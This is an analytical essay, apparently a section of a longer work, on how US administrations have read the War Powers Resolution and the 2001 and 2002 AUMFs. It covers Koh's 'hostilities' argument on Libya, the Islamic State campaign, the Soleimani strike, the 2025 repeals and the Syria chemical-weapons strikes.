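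### Koh's four limits

Koh argued that four limits together kept the operation outside the kind of hostilities Congress had in mind when it wrote the deadline. He was describing the operation after April 4, when US forces moved into a supporting role under NATO.

Koh said the mission was limited because the United States was helping allies protect civilians under a Security Council resolution written for that purpose. US forces mostly supplied intelligence and aerial refueling. US Africa Command, the American military headquarters for the region, counted 3,475 US sorties between March 31 and the end of June. Of those, 801 were strike sorties, and aircraft released weapons on 132. These figures fit Koh's description of a supporting role, but they also mean that American aircraft attacked targets about three times every two days. Richard Lugar, the committee's senior Republican, thought the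 mission had grown into "an all but declared campaign to drive Qadhafi from power".

Lugar also asked about the support work. If US forces found someone providing refueling, intelligence and electronic warfare to the Taliban, would the administration say this person was directly participating in hostilities? Koh replied that lawyers dispute the exact meaning of that phrase in the law of war, and that they have not generally used it to interpret the War Powers Resolution. He did not say how he would classify the person in Lugar's example.

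The facts clearly supported Koh's argument about the exposure of US forces. No American had died or been wounded, and US forces were not exchanging fire with Libyan troops. Critics pointed out that the Pentagon was paying "danger pay" to crews over Libya and on ships near its coast. Koh gave what seems a fair answer, that the Pentagon paid the same supplement in Greece, Jordan and dozens of other countries where nobody thought there were hostilities.

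Koh thought the risk of escalation was low because there were no US ground troops and little chance of a wider war with heavy casualties. He contrasted Libya with the 1991 Gulf War, for which the United States had more than 400,000 troops in the area. He was right that no American ground war would follow, but NATO's operation continued until October 31, more than five months after the deadline. When Lugar asked for the specific limits on the operation's duration, Koh repeated his four limits, none of which concerned time, even though the statute is built around a 60-day period.

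The fourth limit concerned military means. After the handover, American forces carried out only strikes to suppress air defenses and Predator drone strikes on particular targets, and allies flew the overwhelming majority of strike sorties. Koh compared this with the 1999 air war over Kosovo, in which NATO flew more than 14,000 strike sorties and the United States delivered more than 23,000 weapons. The Libya campaign was much smaller, but the comparison does little to show how to classify a campaign somewhere between the two, and Koh did not say how many strikes would amount to hostilities.

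He said the lawyers might have reached a different conclusion if any of the four limits had been missing or present to a different degree. So he was not claiming that drone strikes or air strikes never count as "hostilities".

A more basic problem is that section 5(b) requires the president to end "any use" of US forces for which he had to file a hostilities report. It is hard to see the opening missile strikes as anything but hostilities, so the clock had presumably started in March. The statute lets the president or Congress extend the clock, but has no provision for stopping it because the fighting has eased. Koh therefore needed the April handover to count as the end of one use of force and the start of another, even though US aircraft were still attacking the same enemy in the same war.

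### How Obama chose between his lawyers

Several of the administration's most senior lawyers disagreed with Koh. Charlie Savage of the New York Times first reported the disagreement on June 17, in an article available on Truthout as *Two Top Lawyers Lost to Obama in Libya War Policy Debate*. According to officials he interviewed, Caroline Krass at OLC and Jeh Johnson, the Defense Department's general counsel, had told the White House that US activities in Libya amounted to hostilities. Attorney General Eric Holder supported Krass, while Robert Bauer, the White House counsel, sided with Koh.

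Krass's view was compatible with her April opinion. Under the two-part test, the campaign could be too small to be a war in the constitutional sense and still count as hostilities, because the War Powers Resolution covers more than full-scale war.

Johnson proposed stopping US drone strikes as a compromise, which he suggested would give the United States a better case that its remaining support for NATO could continue past the deadline. Obama decided the law did not require him to change anything.

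Obama also reached the decision in an unusual way. OLC normally collects the agencies' views and then decides which reading of the law is best. The attorney general or the president can overrule OLC, but they rarely do. This time the White House asked Krass to submit her office's thoughts less formally, alongside the views of other agencies' lawyers. After several meetings and phone calls, Obama chose between the competing analyses, so he never had to overrule a formal OLC opinion.

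Savage's account relies on unnamed officials, but the on-the-record statements in his article are consistent with it. A White House spokesman acknowledged "disagreements", and a Justice Department spokesman said the department's views "were heard, as were other views". One official defended the process as legitimate because everyone knew the president would have to decide himself.

Walter Dellinger, who had developed much of the two-part test as head of OLC, called Obama's position "defensible" and consistent with those of earlier administrations. But he thought the Justice Department, and OLC within it, should have decided the legal question after consulting the agencies. Goldsmith, who had also led OLC, found the reading "aggressive" and unpersuasive, though he conceded there was no clear answer.

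Dellinger's complaint about the process seems right, even if one accepts Koh's argument. A president may disagree with OLC, but if he asks several lawyers for informal views and picks one, the office's advice no longer constrains him in the way its own rules describe. He also avoids producing a formal document that Congress might later obtain. House Speaker John Boehner had asked whether OLC agreed with the White House, and he complained on June 16 that he had not received an answer. A newspaper reported the answer the next day.

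### The House votes of June 2011

Goldsmith expected Congress's reaction to settle the matter, because a court ruling was unlikely. The House voted four times in June but did not settle it.

- On June 3 it adopted Boehner's nonbinding resolution, 268 to 145, which opposed sending ground troops and demanded information about the operation.
- The same day it rejected, 148 to 265, a concurrent resolution by Dennis Kucinich ordering US forces out of the operation.
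- On June 24 it refused to authorize the operation for a year, 123 to 295.
- It then rejected, 180 to 238, a bill that would have cut off money for American strikes while still allowing refueling, intelligence, planning and rescue work.

The last vote is a poor measure of support for the bombing because some opponents of the war voted against the bill, thinking its exceptions would approve the rest of the operation. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved an authorization on June 28, the day Koh testified, but the full Senate never voted on it. Kucinich and nine colleagues had meanwhile sued, without success.

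The War Powers Resolution makes continuing a campaign depend on congressional approval, so the House's vote of 123 to 295 against authorizing this one should have mattered most. Defenders of the president could respond that the House also declined to order a withdrawal or cut off money.

Koh also cited statements by congressional leaders as evidence that they accepted his reading. Among them, the Democratic leaders Nancy Pelosi and Harry Reid had said that the operation was lawful, and Boehner had said on June 1 that the administration had legally met the statute's requirements. Koh did not mention that on June 16, after seeing the argument about hostilities, Boehner said it "doesn't pass the straight-face test", given that drone attacks were under way and the campaign was costing $10 million a day.

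### What Congress meant by the word

An early House draft of the War Powers Resolution used the phrase "armed conflict". The subcommittee replaced it with "hostilities", which the 1973 House report described as "somewhat broader in scope". The report added that hostilities could include a confrontation in which nobody had fired a shot, if there was a clear and present danger of armed conflict.

Lugar used this history against Koh by asking whether US forces were in an armed conflict in Libya. Koh said they were, for purposes of international law. If "hostilities" is the broader term, it ought to cover any armed conflict. Koh replied that these were distinct legal questions and that the House report had defined neither term. Chesney (2011), in *Koh's Written Testimony on the WPR*, thought Koh was "struggling" with this argument.

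He had reason to struggle. On Koh's reading, "hostilities" covers less than "armed conflict", even though the subcommittee chose "hostilities" because it was broader. The two admissions do not strictly contradict each other, because the drafters may not have been thinking of the technical meaning of "armed conflict" in international law.

Koh's better evidence came from Jacob Javits, the resolution's main sponsor in the Senate. In 1971 Javits said that the bill relied on "a whole body of experience and precedent" and did not define its terms exactly. When a questioner at a 1973 House hearing called "hostilities" a fuzzy term, Javits agreed and said that the decision "would be for the President to make". A federal judge later concluded, in *Lowry v. Reagan*, that Congress had deliberately left out fixed legal standards.

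This shows that Congress wanted to leave the president some judgment, though not necessarily unlimited judgment. A vague word like "hostilities" can still have clear cases, and bombing another country's army looks like one.

### The 1975 definition and later practice

Congress had not defined "hostilities", so Koh looked to past practice, starting with a 1975 letter to a House committee that had asked how the executive branch understood the word. Monroe Leigh, then the State Department's legal adviser, and Martin Hoffmann, the Pentagon's general counsel, wrote that it meant a situation in which US units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces". They added that the term could be meaningfully defined only in the context of actual facts.

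Koh's argument relies heavily on the word "exchanges". If hostilities require both sides to be shooting, a drone strike on troops who cannot reach the drone may not qualify. But this definition was the executive branch's description of its own obligations, and Congress did not write it into the statute.

Koh also relied on OLC's 1980 opinion, which had excluded "sporadic military or paramilitary attacks on our armed forces stationed abroad" from "hostilities". That exception makes sense for occasional attacks on American troops, since a president should not have to close a base after 60 days because someone fired at it. Applying it to attacks that the United States itself carries out week after week is a considerable stretch.

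His historical examples are troublesome for a different reason. Koh noted that earlier administrations had not applied the deadline in Lebanon or Grenada in 1983, or in Somalia in 1993, although Americans were fighting and dying:

| Operation | US forces, according to Koh | US losses, according to Koh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lebanon, 1983 | About 1,600 marines, with 2,000 more nearby | Four marines killed and several dozen wounded in repeated attacks |
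| Grenada, 1983 | 1,900 | Nearly 20 killed and nearly 100 wounded |
| Somalia, 1993 | Several thousand by May, down from 25,000 | More than two dozen soldiers killed in ground combat |

Compared with these operations, Libya was very safe for US forces. But if Grenada was not hostilities, then the word does not cover even a ground battle in which both sides are shooting, and the 1975 definition was wrong. It seems more likely that administrations avoided the word because they disliked the consequences of using it.

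Congress did not always accept the executive branch's view of what counted as hostilities. In 1983, it passed a law that authorized the marines to stay in Lebanon for 18 months and stated that this was the specific authorization the War Powers Resolution required. That law would have been unnecessary if Congress had accepted that there were no hostilities in Lebanon.

Koh had a stronger answer to an objection based on section 8(c). Under that section, the "introduction" of US forces includes assigning them to coordinate or accompany foreign troops who are engaged in hostilities. NATO's other members were plainly bombing Libya, so critics argued that American support for them started the 60-day clock. Koh replied that section 8(c) triggers a duty to report but not to withdraw. Otherwise, he said, a president might need a new law to keep a single American adviser with a foreign unit. Chesney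 thought this arguably defeated the objection.

Still, Koh's treatment of the word "introduction" seems somewhat inconsistent. He said that the statute's definition of it has no bearing on the deadline, but elsewhere in his testimony he stressed that the deadline is tied to the "introduction" of US forces "into hostilities". He took that wording as a sign that Congress was worried about putting Americans in danger.

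### The Kosovo opinion of 2000

Bill Clinton's lawyers had handled the same deadline differently. In 1999 they advised that Congress had approved the bombing of Yugoslavia by funding it. The Office of Legal Counsel set out that advice in writing in *Authorization for Continuing Hostilities in Kosovo* (2000).

OLC counted the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit from March 26, 1999, when Clinton reported the air strikes, to May 25. In April he asked Congress for $6 billion for Kosovo, and on May 21 he signed an emergency spending law with more than $5 billion for the conflict. The law did not mention the War Powers Resolution, although section 8(a) of the resolution requires this of any spending law meant to approve hostilities.

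OLC answered that one Congress cannot bind a later one, a principle courts have accepted since the early republic. The Constitution lets Congress approve a war by funding it, so the Congress of 1973 could not require its successors to use particular words. OLC therefore treated section 8(a) as a background principle. It counts against finding approval in an ambiguous spending law, but it does not apply if a later Congress clearly means to approve the fighting.

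OLC then argued that Congress had clearly intended in 1999 to let the bombing continue. Clinton had asked for the money to keep bombing, and members had discussed the 60-day deadline in debate. The law also required him to report within 30 days on the operation and on the further units he planned to send. OLC thought these requirements made sense only if the bombing could continue past May 25.

The general principle is hard to dispute, but its application to Kosovo is much less convincing. The House passed the final bill only three weeks after its tied vote on authorizing the air strikes. The bill also paid for refugee aid, general military needs and hurricane relief in Central America, so members had plenty of other reasons to vote for it. Paul Friedman, the trial judge in *Campbell v. Clinton*, wrote in a footnote that the spending law was not an authorization under the War Powers Resolution.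 OLC acknowledged the footnote but disagreed with it.

The most important part of OLC's Kosovo opinion for Libya is its assumption that an air campaign without ground troops counted as hostilities. OLC looked for approval that Congress had given before the War Powers Resolution deadline, and found it in a spending law. Obama had no comparable law in 2011. Koh distinguished Kosovo by its size, and that campaign was larger, but the opinion still shows that executive branch lawyers had applied the deadline to an air war.

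### Whether a one-sided air war can count

The most serious objection to Koh's reading is that it favors the stronger side. A country with advanced drones and missiles can kill many people without putting its own forces in much danger. If the existence of hostilities depends on that danger, a president with such weapons has less need to ask Congress about continuing a war than one without them.

Koh denied being indifferent to the deaths of non-Americans. He argued that Congress in 1973 was mainly concerned with the safety of US troops and with wars it could not get out of, like Vietnam. A few drones are easier to withdraw than an army, and that difference is relevant to a statute whose main purpose was to prevent long wars that Congress had not voted for.

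But Koh's description of Vietnam included secret bombing campaigns, so the Congress of 1973 was reacting to more than the deaths of American soldiers. Air strikes can also start a wider war even when the pilots come home safely. Louis Fisher, a specialist on war powers, testified at the same hearing. In *Libya and War Powers* (2011), he examined the claim about hostilities along with other administration arguments. According to Common Dreams' *War Powers Expert Disputes Obama Administration Justification for Libya Military Action* (2011), he concluded that the president had to seek authorization from Congress to continue.

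An air war could still count as "hostilities" on Koh's reading, so the objection is too strong if it means that one never could. He treated the scale of the bombing as a separate factor and cited Kosovo as a much more serious case. A campaign of that size would presumably count as hostilities even if the enemy could not hit a single plane. In his written answers, he also said the administration would keep monitoring the operation in case it needed to take further steps under the statute.

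Koh's reading is better understood as an argument for one small supporting operation, with allies in the lead and a UN mandate. But his four limits do not appear in the statute, so another administration can rely on the ones that suit it. The Friends Committee on National Legislation's *Efforts to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution and the Meaning of "Hostilities"* (2026) describes how the Trump administration later claimed that its attacks on suspected drug boats were part of an armed conflict but were not hostilities, because they put no US service members at risk.

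## The Islamic State, 2014: new enemies fought under the statutes of 2001 and 2002

In August 2014 Barack Obama ordered air strikes in Iraq on the Islamic State, a jihadist group that had captured Mosul, the country's second-largest city. Congress had not voted on this campaign either, and it was still going on more than two years later. Within weeks of the first strikes, the administration claimed that Congress had already approved the campaign in the Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF), passed after the September 11 attacks. Obama therefore did not need to argue, as he had over Libya, that the bombing fell short of "hostilities". If the AUMF claim is right, neither the 60-day clock nor the Office of Legal Counsel's (OLC's) two-part test applies, because both concern fighting that Congress has not authorized.

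### The text of 2001 and the "associated forces" added to it

Stephen Preston, the Pentagon's general counsel, quoted the operative words of the 2001 AUMF in *The Legal Framework for the United States' Use of Military Force*, a speech to international lawyers in April 2015. The statute allows the president to "use all necessary and appropriate force" against nations, organizations or persons that he determines "planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the September 11 attacks, or "harbored such organizations or persons". The purpose of the force is to prevent future terrorism against the United States "by such nations, organizations or persons".

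The 2001 statute covers al-Qaeda and the Taliban without naming either, because al-Qaeda carried out the September 11 attacks and the Taliban, who ruled Afghanistan, sheltered it. The statute sets no end date or geographical limit. It lets the president decide who was responsible, but he has to find a link to September 11. A group with no such link is not covered, even if it is planning to kill Americans, because the words about future terrorism refer back to the same organizations.

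The phrase "associated forces" does not appear in the 2001 statute. The Justice Department used it in a March 2009 brief opposing lawsuits by prisoners at Guantanamo Bay. The department argued that the power to use force includes the power to detain enemy fighters, and that principles from the law of war help identify those fighters. It therefore claimed authority to hold members and substantial supporters of al-Qaeda, the Taliban, and any "associated forces" fighting the United States or its partners. The federal appeals court in Washington adopted this reading, and in 2011 Congress put almost the same words into its annual defense act.

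Jeh Johnson, Preston's predecessor, explained in 2012 how the government decides whether a group qualifies. It must be an organized, armed group that has entered the fight alongside al-Qaeda, and it must be a co-belligerent, meaning that it fights on al-Qaeda's side in hostilities against the United States or its partners. Terrorist acts or sympathy for al-Qaeda alone are not enough.

The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2016) claimed that all three branches had recognized that the 2001 AUMF authorizes force against associated forces. This slightly overstates the record, because the court rulings and the 2011 act concerned detention. Still, it seems reasonable to infer authority to attack from authority to detain, because Congress described detention in the 2011 act as part of the power to use force, and it would be odd if the military could hold a group's members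 as wartime enemies but could not fight the group. Congress did not say which groups qualify, however. Senior officials decide that, often relying on secret intelligence, and brief Congress on the operations.

Preston testified in May 2014 about which groups the 2001 AUMF covered, and he updated his account in the 2015 speech. The White House published a new list in December 2016. By then the United States was using force under the 2001 AUMF in six countries.

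| Country | May 2014 | April 2015 | December 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Afghanistan | Al-Qaeda, the Taliban and certain other groups | The same | The same, plus the Islamic State |
| Yemen | Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula | The same | The same |
| Somalia | Individual members of al-Qaeda | The same | Al-Qaeda, plus al-Shabaab as a group |
| Libya | Individual members of al-Qaeda | The same | The same, plus the Islamic State |
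| Syria | None | Al-Qaeda's branch there and the Islamic State | The same |
| Iraq | None | The Islamic State | The same |

The government added al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group, because it had pledged loyalty to al-Qaeda, regarded the United States as an enemy, and was responsible for attacks and plots against Americans in East Africa. Those facts fit Johnson's test fairly well. The Islamic State is a harder case because it had broken with al-Qaeda.

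### The first strikes, under Article II

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) defended Obama's first strikes on the Islamic State under Article II, without relying on the 2001 AUMF. *Targeted Airstrikes Against the Islamic State of Iraq and the Levant* (2014) records the advice that OLC gave before the strikes. Karl Thompson, OLC's principal deputy, signed the opinion on December 30, nearly five months after the bombing began.

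On August 8 US aircraft began attacking fighters advancing on Erbil, where American diplomats and military advisers worked. They also attacked fighters besieging Mount Sinjar, where thousands of people, mostly from the Yezidi religious minority, had fled without enough food or water. Over the next month Obama approved strikes around the Mosul Dam, the besieged Shiite town of Amirli and the Haditha Dam. A failure of the Mosul Dam could have sent floodwater as far as Baghdad and, by one estimate, killed as many as 500,000 people.

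Thompson could cite stronger national interests than Caroline Krass could for Libya. Americans were in danger at Erbil, and those at the Baghdad embassy would be in danger if either dam failed. Iraq's government had asked for help, and the Islamic State was threatening to massacre civilians. Thompson relied on combinations of these interests and did not say any one of them would have been enough. He did not claim Americans were at risk at Sinjar or Amirli, so his justification for those strikes depended on Iraq's request and the danger to civilians.

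His argument about the humanitarian interest is the least well supported. He conceded that earlier OLC opinions had often emphasized other interests, even when presidents stressed humanitarian aims, but he answered that OLC had "never suggested" that preventing a humanitarian catastrophe could not count. That is an argument from silence, though his historical examples support it somewhat, since George H. W. Bush had described the 1992 mission to Somalia as humanitarian.

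In the opinions on Haiti and Bosnia, Walter Dellinger had treated an invitation as evidence that a mission was not a war. Thompson instead treated a partner's request mainly as a national interest, which put it under the first part of the test. He noted in a footnote that the two-part test was "a recent refinement" and that older opinions had often rested on a single question. His approach fits Iraq better, because the government's consent did nothing to reduce the Islamic State's resistance. It also gives presidents another way to satisfy the first part.

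On the second part, Thompson concluded that the strikes were not a war in the constitutional sense. Obama had ruled out combat troops, and each operation had a narrow aim in a small area. But Obama had refused to give a timetable, and on September 10, four days after approving the Haditha strikes, he announced a "systematic campaign of airstrikes" against the group in Iraq and, if necessary, Syria. Thompson acknowledged that Obama was already working on this larger strategy when he approved the Haditha strikes, but understood the strikes to be separate from it. He did not consider whether Article II allowed the larger strategy, because the White House had not asked him to.

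This exposes a weakness in a test based on what the president plans. If a president orders a long campaign in short installments, each installment can look limited. The 60-day clock raises a similar problem. Between August 8 and September 8, Obama sent Congress four separate reports on the strikes. If the strikes were one operation, the 60 days that began with the first report ended on October 7. Once he relied on a statute, he no longer had to defend treating the strikes as separate operations.

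### The Islamic State as al-Qaeda's descendant

Preston traced the Islamic State back to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a militant who had known Osama bin Laden before September 11. Zarqawi's group began attacks in Iraq in 2003. In 2004 he pledged allegiance to bin Laden, who endorsed him as al-Qaeda's leader in Iraq. US forces fought the group, at times almost every day, until they left the country in 2011. The group later took the name Islamic State and, in 2014, split from al-Qaeda's leadership. Preston argued that the 2001 AUMF had covered the group since at least 2004, and that the split did not end this coverage because the group was still fighting the war against the United States that it had joined under bin Laden.

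He said that any other reading would let an enemy escape the statute by splitting into rival factions while it kept attacking Americans. He added that the Islamic State claimed to be the true executor of bin Laden's legacy, and that some members of al-Qaeda-aligned groups had declared allegiance to it. He denied that the government was expanding its authority, saying that this reading had brought "zero" new groups under the statute. But he conceded that "we would be having a different conversation" if the Islamic State had appeared from nowhere a year earlier, with no history with bin Laden.

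Nothing in this history connects the Islamic State to the September 11 attacks. Preston did not claim that Zarqawi took part in them, and Zarqawi's group joined al-Qaeda three years later. The argument therefore depends on treating the group as part of al-Qaeda or as an associated force from 2004, and then on keeping it covered by the 2001 statute after the two separated. Johnson's test makes the second step harder to defend, because an associated force must be a co-belligerent *with* al-Qaeda. By late 2014 the United States was bombing both the Islamic State and al-Qaeda's branch in Syria, which were on opposite sides of what Preston called a "power struggle".

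His point about rival factions is sound but limited. When an army splits, a faction that keeps fighting the same enemy is still in the war. But by 2014 the Islamic State was also trying to build a state across Syria and Iraq, and much of its fighting was against Iraqi forces and local minorities. It is debatable whether this was still the war of 2004. The group's claim to bin Laden's legacy adds very little to the argument, because any jihadist group could make the same claim.

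The Intercept (2015) reported that Harold Koh, who had defended the Libya campaign, thought the administration had a weak legal argument for tying the air strikes to a law passed days after September 11. Human Rights First (2015), an advocacy group, argued that the government had stretched the 2001 AUMF far beyond its original purpose. It wanted Congress to set an end date for the law.

In its 2016 report, the White House also cited Congress's funding of the campaign. After announcing the campaign in 2014, Obama requested and received $5.6 billion for specific military activities against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, and Congress later provided another $5 billion. Congress also approved aid to groups fighting the Islamic State and required regular reports on the campaign's cost and progress. The White House argued that Congress did all this knowing which statutes the president was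 relying on.

This argument was more careful than OLC's claim in 2000 that a spending law had itself authorized the bombing of Yugoslavia, because the White House treated the money as evidence that Congress accepted its reading of an existing authorization. The evidence was also stronger, since Congress had repeatedly voted money for this particular campaign. But under section 8(a) of the War Powers Resolution, if the 2001 AUMF does not itself cover the Islamic State, spending laws cannot authorize the fighting unless they do so specifically. Captain Nathan Smith's lawsuit, discussed earlier, ended without a ruling on whether the campaign was legal.

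Obama asked Congress for a new authorization in February 2015. According to The Intercept, his draft covered the Islamic State and "associated persons or forces", had no geographical limits and would have expired after three years. It ruled out long, large-scale ground combat but allowed special operations and rescue missions. Congress never enacted it. Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025) mentions no significant war powers measure that became law between the 2002 Iraq authorization and the 2025 repeals.

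Obama's request for a new law is weak evidence that he lacked authority, because Preston gave other reasons for it. He said a new law would show that the two branches were united and would fit this enemy better than statutes more than a decade old. Congress's failure to act is also hard to interpret. The draft did not touch the 2001 AUMF, so members had good reason to think the bombing would continue whether they passed it or not. Voting for it meant taking responsibility for the war, while doing nothing had few consequences for them. A broad reading of an old statute therefore makes a new vote less likely.

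The government's reading of the 2001 AUMF is arguable for the Islamic State, which US troops had fought for years as al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq. It is less persuasive for other enemies, because few have a comparable history. The statute did not cover the Syrian government, for example, so later strikes on it needed another legal basis.

Preston also relied on the 2002 AUMF, in which Congress authorized force against "the continuing threat posed by Iraq". At the time, that mainly meant Saddam Hussein's government, which US forces overthrew in 2003. Preston said the executive branch had always read the statute as also covering efforts to help establish a stable, democratic Iraq and to deal with terrorist threats coming from its territory. On that reading, it supported strikes on the Islamic State in Iraq and, where those purposes required it, in Syria. The Heritage Foundation's *Repeal the 1991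 and 2002 Gulf and Iraq War Authorizations* found it odd that the Obama administration used this law while signaling that it wanted Congress to repeal it.

### The killing of Qassem Soleimani

The Trump administration used the same reading of the 2002 AUMF to justify the drone strike that killed Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad on January 2, 2020. Soleimani commanded the Qods Force, the part of Iran's military that supports armed groups abroad. Anderson (2021), in *Justice Department Releases OLC Memo on Soleimani Strike*, notes that the strike also killed several leaders of Kata'ib Hizballah, an Iraqi militia backed by Iran. Six days earlier, the militia had attacked an air base in Kirkuk and killed an American contractor. Trump then ordered strikes on its sites in Iraq and Syria, and on December 31 the militia and its allies organized a violent demonstration that damaged the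 US embassy in Baghdad.

Steven Engel, then head of the Office of Legal Counsel, signed *January 2020 Airstrike in Iraq Against Qassem Soleimani* on March 10, 2020. The Justice Department released it in July 2021 with large parts removed. The surviving text gives Article II as one basis for the strike and the 2002 AUMF as another.

In his Article II analysis, Engel found that the strike served to protect US personnel, deter further Iranian attacks and weaken the militias. Senior officials had concluded that Soleimani was "actively developing plans" for more attacks on Americans in the region. Engel noted that a president can take defensive measures to protect US forces, but he thought this operation also called for the second part of the test. That was sensible because the target was a senior officer of a foreign state with a large missile arsenal.

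Engel described the operation as a single strike by an unmanned aircraft, not aimed at taking territory or changing Iran's government. He also considered whether it might start a larger war. Trump's national security team had advised that a full-scale war was unlikely and that the strike might even calm the conflict by deterring further attacks. Five days after the strike, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq, injuring US personnel but killing no one. Engel thought this appeared to confirm the advice.

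In a letter asking the attorney general to release and withdraw OLC opinions, Senator Durbin cited the same missile attack as evidence that the risk of escalation had been significant and predictable. Engel is right that the feared war did not follow, but an unlikely war can still be a serious risk, and readers of the released text cannot check the intelligence behind the forecast. Engel also limited his conclusion to hostilities "directly resulting from the strike", which makes it easier to ignore slower retaliation, like the Pan Am bombing two years after the 1986 air strikes on Libya.

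On the 2002 AUMF, Engel followed Preston's 2015 account almost word for word. He wrote that the executive branch had long read the law as authorizing force to help establish a stable, democratic Iraq and to address terrorist threats from the country. Those threats could come from militias or "other armed groups in Iraq" as well as from its government. The Qods Force was supporting and directing militias in Iraq that attacked US troops, and the operation was limited to Soleimani's presence in Iraq and his work with those militias. The Defense Department's general counsel defended the strike on the same two grounds in a public speech.

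*No War With Iran Legal Explainer* (2020), by the advocacy group Win Without War, quotes two former government lawyers, Brian Egan and Tess Bridgeman, who saw "no viable argument" that the 2002 AUMF could apply to Iran. According to Durbin, bipartisan majorities in both chambers also rejected that interpretation. Engel's claim was narrower than a general power to fight Iran, because it depended on Soleimani's activities inside Iraq. But it still changed the threat the law covers from one posed by Iraq to one located there. On that reading, the law could cover the officers of any foreign state that supported attacks on Americans in Iraq. Obama's lawyers had already made most of this change to fight the Islamic State.

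### The statutes after December 2025

Congress has since repealed the 2002 AUMF. According to JURIST's *US Senate votes to repeal Iraq military authorizations* (2025), the House voted in June 2021 to repeal both that law and the 1991 Gulf War authorization, and the Senate did the same in March 2023. Neither attempt became law. In October 2025 the Senate added the repeal to the annual defense bill through an amendment by Democrat Tim Kaine and Republican Todd Young. Rudaw's *US House repeals Iraq war authorities as 2001 counter-terrorism mandate stands* reports that the House approved it by 312 to 112.

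Donald Trump signed the bill on December 18, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025). Congress repealed the Iraq authorizations in section 8370 of the act. Roll Call described this as the first repeal of a war authorization since Congress withdrew the Gulf of Tonkin resolution in 1971.

The repeal takes little authority away from presidents. The Biden administration had said its operations in Iraq did not rely on either law, according to a summary by the American Society of International Law. A president who wanted to repeat the Soleimani strike could no longer cite the 2002 AUMF, but Engel had concluded that Article II alone was enough.

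The 2001 AUMF is still in force. The White House's *Use of Military Force and Related National Security Operations* (2026) cites it for detention at Guantanamo Bay in 2025, but attributes that year's uses of force in Iran, Iraq, Nigeria, Somalia, Syria, Yemen, the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific to Article II. This is a large change from 2016, when the government relied on the 2001 AUMF to fight the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, al-Shabaab in Somalia and al-Qaeda in Yemen. Rudaw describes the 2001 AUMF as the current basis for fighting the Islamic State, but the White House report is better evidence of what authority the Trump administration claims.

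A president who relies on Article II does not have to connect a target to al-Qaeda, but he again faces, at least in principle, the 60-day clock and the second part of OLC's test. The 2026 account lists places instead of groups, so it does not show which groups the administration still considers covered by the 2001 AUMF. The president could return to the statute later. In 2016 the White House wrote that leaving an al-Qaeda or Taliban affiliate off its list did not mean it had finally ruled out applying the 2001 AUMF to that group.

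## Syria, 2013 and 2018: strikes on chemical-weapons facilities

The Syrian government had no link to the September 11 attacks, so a president could not use the 2001 AUMF to justify bombing it and had to rely on Article II. Barack Obama and Donald Trump both considered strikes after Bashar al-Assad's forces used poison gas on civilians. Obama asked Congress for approval in 2013 and never ordered an attack. Trump ordered attacks in 2017 and 2018 without asking Congress. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) defended the 2018 attack in an opinion that recognized a new national interest as a reason for using force.

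### Obama's request to Congress

On August 21, 2013, a chemical attack killed many civilians in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Obama's senior advisers, including Secretary of State John Kerry and Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel, largely agreed that the United States should respond with force, the Press Herald reported. At the end of the month, Obama abruptly announced that he would ask Congress for approval first, although he said he had the authority to act without it.

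His lawyers had given him similar advice. *The New OLC Opinion on Syria Brings Obama Legal Rationales Out of the Shadows* (Goldsmith, 2018) cites a book by Charlie Savage of the New York Times and describes an unsigned, undated memorandum on a "hypothetical case" in which Assad used chemical weapons. According to the memorandum, the president could cite a national interest in "trying to impede the use or proliferation of chemical weapons". The lawyers who worked on it urged him to consider going to Congress but did not say the law required it. They concluded that he could act alone based partly on the 1999 Kosovo campaign, according to Lawfare.

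White House counsel Kathryn Ruemmler gave the public explanation in an interview with Savage that Lawfare quoted. She said Obama believed a strike would be lawful under domestic and international law even without approval from Congress or the UN Security Council, but that the "novel circumstances" had led him to seek Congress's agreement to make the strike more legitimate. The circumstances seem to have been novel mainly under international law, where Ruemmler conceded that an attack "may not fit under a traditionally recognized legal basis." Obama had a Security Council resolution for Libya, but *Presidential War Powers as an Interactive Dynamic* notes that he had none in 2013.

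Obama also had time to seek a vote, so he could not have argued that waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the strike. BuzzFeed News' *White House Makes Clear We Can Attack Syria Without Congress* reported that his spokesman, Jay Carney, said that according to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a strike would have the desired effect "in a day or a week or a month".

Accounts of Obama's real reasons differ. Ben Rhodes, one of his aides, told Savage that the lawyers could perhaps have "come up with a theory", but that Obama told his staff he agreed with the narrower view of presidential power he had stated as a candidate in 2007. A writer for Just Security who retold this account thought the lawyers' discomfort was actually about international law. If Rhodes is right, Obama publicly claimed a power that he privately doubted he had.

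The vote never took place. Kerry said offhand that Assad could end the crisis by placing his chemical weapons under international control, and Vladimir Putin and Syria's foreign minister accepted the idea. The White House played it down at first, but Obama then endorsed it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). On September 27 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2118, which required Syria to declare and destroy its chemical weapons.

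When Obama asked Congress to authorize strikes on Syria, a commentary published by the Carnegie Endowment (2013) predicted that he would find it very hard to order anything of similar size without going back to Congress for support. It described the planned attack as a couple of days of strikes with perhaps 100 cruise missiles. The prediction proved wrong within a year, when Obama began bombing the Islamic State under Article II. In 2018, Trump fired about 100 missiles at Syria without a vote in Congress.

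### The attacks of 2017 and 2018

In April 2017 Syria used the nerve agent sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. President Trump responded with 58 missiles aimed at the Shayrat airfield, where the planes that carried out the sarin attack had taken off. The missiles damaged or destroyed a fifth of the Syrian air force's working planes, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *April 2018 Airstrikes Against Syrian Chemical-Weapons Facilities* (2018), which deals mainly with the 2018 strikes.

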